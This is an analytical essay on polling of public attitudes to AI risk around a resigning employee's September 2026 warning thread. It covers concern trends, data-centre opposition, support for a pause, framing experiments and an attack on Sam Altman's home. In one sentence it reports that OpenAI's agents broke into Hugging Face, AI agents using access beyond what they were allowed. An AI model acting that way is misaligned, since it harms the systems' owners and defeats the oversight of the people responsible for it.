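Quinnipiac's March poll had a margin of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin on the difference is about 4.7 points, so a fall of 2 points is no evidence of change. Quinnipiac describes the result as "little changed". This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test of whether September's warnings made Americans think worse of AI, and it showed no effect. But Quinnipiac asked about people's daily lives, and someone could have begun to fear that humans will lose control of AI in ten years without expecting it to do more harm in their own daily life.

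Navigator's question about priorities is the best measure of salience. The rise in the share naming AI, from 7% to 16%, is hard to explain by chance, since even with only 1,000 people in each poll, the weighted margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 points. AI remained far behind the leading concerns, which were rising prices (60%), employment and the wider economy (44%), and healthcare (38%). People could name several priorities, so Navigator's 16% isn't comparable with the 6% in The Argument's poll.

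Navigator's polls were nine months apart, which makes it hard to tell what caused the nine-point rise in salience. In that time, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than a thousand AI company staff signed a letter about slowing down, and data centres became a major political issue. Coxon's thread came at the very end of the period and may have caused much of the rise or almost none of it.

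Since at least April 2023, YouGov has used the same wording to ask Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. Its September 2026 article *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Because the figures are three years apart, they are even less useful than Navigator's for judging the effect of one week's news.

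The poll questions CBS released in May were about jobs, government policy and the motives of AI companies. In September, CBS asked whether AI models would act on their own to harm people, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that they would. Without an earlier answer to that question, the September poll can't show whether this worry had grown.

In Britain, YouGov asked on 10 September, two days after the thread, whether AI "ending all human life is a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Its American question was about concern, and people can consider an outcome realistic without being concerned about it, or the reverse. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presents its findings as a response to that week's warnings. However, a rise in worry measured in the week of a warning may have begun long before, as it had in the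 United States.

### Trends that began before September

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare. The four American series below all end before Coxon's thread. The YouGov figures come from YouGov (2023) for April, YouGov (2023) for November, MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* for late 2024, and YouGov (2025). The other three series come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Quinnipiac's March release.

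| Share of Americans | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | – | – | – | 44% | 55% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | – | 46%, then 43% | 36% | 37%, then 43% | 45% |

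Three of the four measures rose in the year or so before the thread. In the YouGov series, concern about extinction rose from 36% in late 2024 to 45% in early April 2026, or about 0.6 points a month. At that pace, it would have reached about 48% by mid-September even if Coxon had posted nothing. A pollster who found 48% that month might have credited the post with a three-point rise that only continued the earlier trend. The assumption of a steady rise is doubtful, however, because concern was as high in April 2023 as in April 2026 and fell in between.

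In Pew's surveys, by contrast, concern about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has barely changed since. The rise followed the release of ChatGPT and coincided with the release of GPT-4, the open letter asking for a six-month pause, and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. Annual polls can't show how much each event contributed.

A stable overall figure can also hide opposite changes within groups. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who told Pew they were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55%, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a similar pattern by party. From late 2024 to August 2026, confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans,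 while the overall figure stayed at 46%. A national average might therefore show no change even if Coxon's thread frightened Democrats and irritated Republicans.

More frequent polls would help researchers account for trends in opinion, but not for the effects of other news. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof on the day Coxon resigned, and Amodei's essay on slowing down followed four days later. By the time Quinnipiac published its poll, Americans had also heard weeks of politicians' replies to Coxon. Even a pollster who had interviewed thousands of people every day that month could not have separated the effect of the thread from that of the proof. A pollster whose first interviews after the thread took place the following week would also have had to account for Amodei's essay.

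### The shift against data centres

Opinion on data centres changed more than opinion on AI itself. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured this better than most polls could, because largely the same people answered both rounds, the first from 17 February to 20 March and the second from 16 June to 19 July. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and support fell from 21% to 14%. The share who expected AI's effect on the United States to be negative went from 42% to 39%, a difference well within the margin of error.

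Interviewing the same people twice makes a change in opinion easier to detect. Annenberg estimated that opposition rose 11.8 points when it treated its two waves as separate samples, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 to 16.6. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, the estimated rise was 12.5 points, with an interval from 9.0 to 16.1. The second interval is about a quarter narrower because each person is compared with their own earlier answer, so differences in who was sampled have less effect on the estimate.

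These results make it less likely that the 26-point rise in opposition that Navigator found was a response to September's warnings. A large part of the shift had probably happened by July, and it had little to do with AI escaping human control. Among opponents of a local data centre in Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. The share of people who said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI also stayed at a little over three-quarters in both Annenberg waves.

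The measured level of opposition again depends on the question. Quinnipiac found 65% opposed in March, while Annenberg found 49% at about the same time. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and 30% did. Comparing Quinnipiac's March figure with Annenberg's summer figure would wrongly suggest that opposition fell slightly during months when it was rising fast.

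Opinion about one AI issue, data centres, shifted by 12 points in four months. The cause seems to have been a practical grievance that people could connect with their own bills. This fits Jain's idea that theoretical dangers become political when they affect people's lives, but a well-run campaign by local opponents or more construction could also explain the shift.

### Support for slowing down or stopping

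No pollster appears to have asked the public the same question about pausing AI just before and just after the thread. Polls that asked different questions found very different levels of support. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute in the autumn of 2025, found just under two-thirds in favour of a pause. In Politico's poll a year later, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough for development to pause. The institute paid for the first poll and has campaigned for a pause since 2023, which is a reason to read the poll's questions with care, but a difference in wording could produce a gap of this size even if both polls were written in good faith.

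When Quinnipiac gave people four options in September, 47% wanted companies to slow down development of powerful AI systems, and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. People who would choose a pause over carrying on as before may prefer slowing down when a pollster offers it. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. On this question, the public seems closer to Amodei's position than to the temporary ban on improving models that Coxon suggested.

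More people support general aims than particular measures. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 86% in Quinnipiac's poll supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. These majorities include people who would disagree about any specific law. According to Landymore, Trump voters and Harris voters differed by 10 points on whether AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity (60% and 70%) and by 14 points on a pause (44% and 58%).

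Annenberg asked the same question about regulation twice, both times before September. The share saying the government had done too little went from 65% to 68%, which could be chance. On a similar Quinnipiac question, the share rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Support for regulation was high, and perhaps rising slightly, well before Coxon posted.

People also seem able to distrust AI companies and still believe their warnings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but in Politico's poll only 26% thought those leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. People who think badly of a company may find it easy to believe that its products are dangerous.

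Most Americans also did not share Coxon's main fear. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

### Experiments on reading about extinction

Experiments avoid the problem of other news because researchers randomly assign who reads a warning, and both groups live through the same events. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) used this method in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested whether talk of extinction draws concern away from harms such as bias and misinformation, a common complaint since the open letter of 2023.

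In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate ones. Participants were more worried about immediate harms than about existential risk to begin with.

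This is good evidence that warnings can change what people say they believe, at least right after reading them. It also counts against the simplest form of the distraction argument, which assumes the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide among issues. However, people can report concern about any number of issues. They have to prioritize when they rank issues, as members of Congress do when they decide which hearings to hold. Extinction warnings could still push bias or privacy down a ranking without making anyone less concerned about them. An experiment that asked participants to rank AI's harms against one another, and against healthcare and prices, would be a better test of the distraction argument.

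Headlines in a survey could also affect opinion more or less than they would on social media. Survey participants have to read what the researcher shows them, whereas on X they might scroll past it. But they don't see their friends arguing about the warning, a resigning employee's colleagues agreeing with him, or the same warning ten times in a week.

An experiment with Coxon's thread would have been most informative in its first hours, because by the following evening many people in a comparison group would already have read it. Researchers could still learn something from an existing panel. Annenberg had interviewed 1,241 people twice by July, so researchers could interview them again, ask whether they had seen the thread, and compare how opinions changed among those who had and those who hadn't. People who follow AI news would be more likely to have seen it and may have been growing more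 worried anyway, but the two earlier interviews would show at least some of that difference.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Polls are weak evidence of whether warnings lead anyone to violence. If one reader in a million were prepared to attack somebody, a survey of 3,008 people would almost certainly not include such a reader, and any who were included would be unlikely to admit it.

In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, injuring nobody. Police arrested a man outside OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards and said he had threatened to burn the building down. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document about the danger that AI posed to humanity. If they are right, fear of AI was probably part of the motive. The document alone doesn't show whether he got that fear from social media, books, AI executives' own warnings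 or somewhere else, or why he acted on it when other frightened people did not.

The attack took place five months before Coxon's thread, so the thread can't have contributed. Earlier posts may have, but one case can't show that they did. A man already inclined to violence may look for a cause that seems to justify it, and he would then read alarming material whether or not it changed him. Investigators could learn more about this man from the order of events, such as whether he talked about violence before he became interested in AI.

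Even a clear answer about him would not show that online rhetoric makes attacks more common. That would require comparing the rate of violence among people who read such warnings with the rate among similar people who don't, and one attack is far too few to estimate a rate. A single attack in a year is statistically compatible with averages ranging from one every 40 years to more than five a year. For the same reason, the rarity of such attacks so far does not show that the rhetoric is harmless.
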